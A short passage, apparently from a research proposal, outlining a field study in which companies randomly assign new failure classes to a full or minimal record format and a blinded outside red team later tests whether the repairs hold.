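People may decide differently when they are spending real money, so a second study should take place inside companies. Each company would randomly assign new classes of failure to its usual format or to the minimal record. Three months later, an outside red team that didn't know which format had been used would try to get around each repair. If the repairs held up equally well under both formats, the extra fields would not be worth recording as a way to improve repairs.
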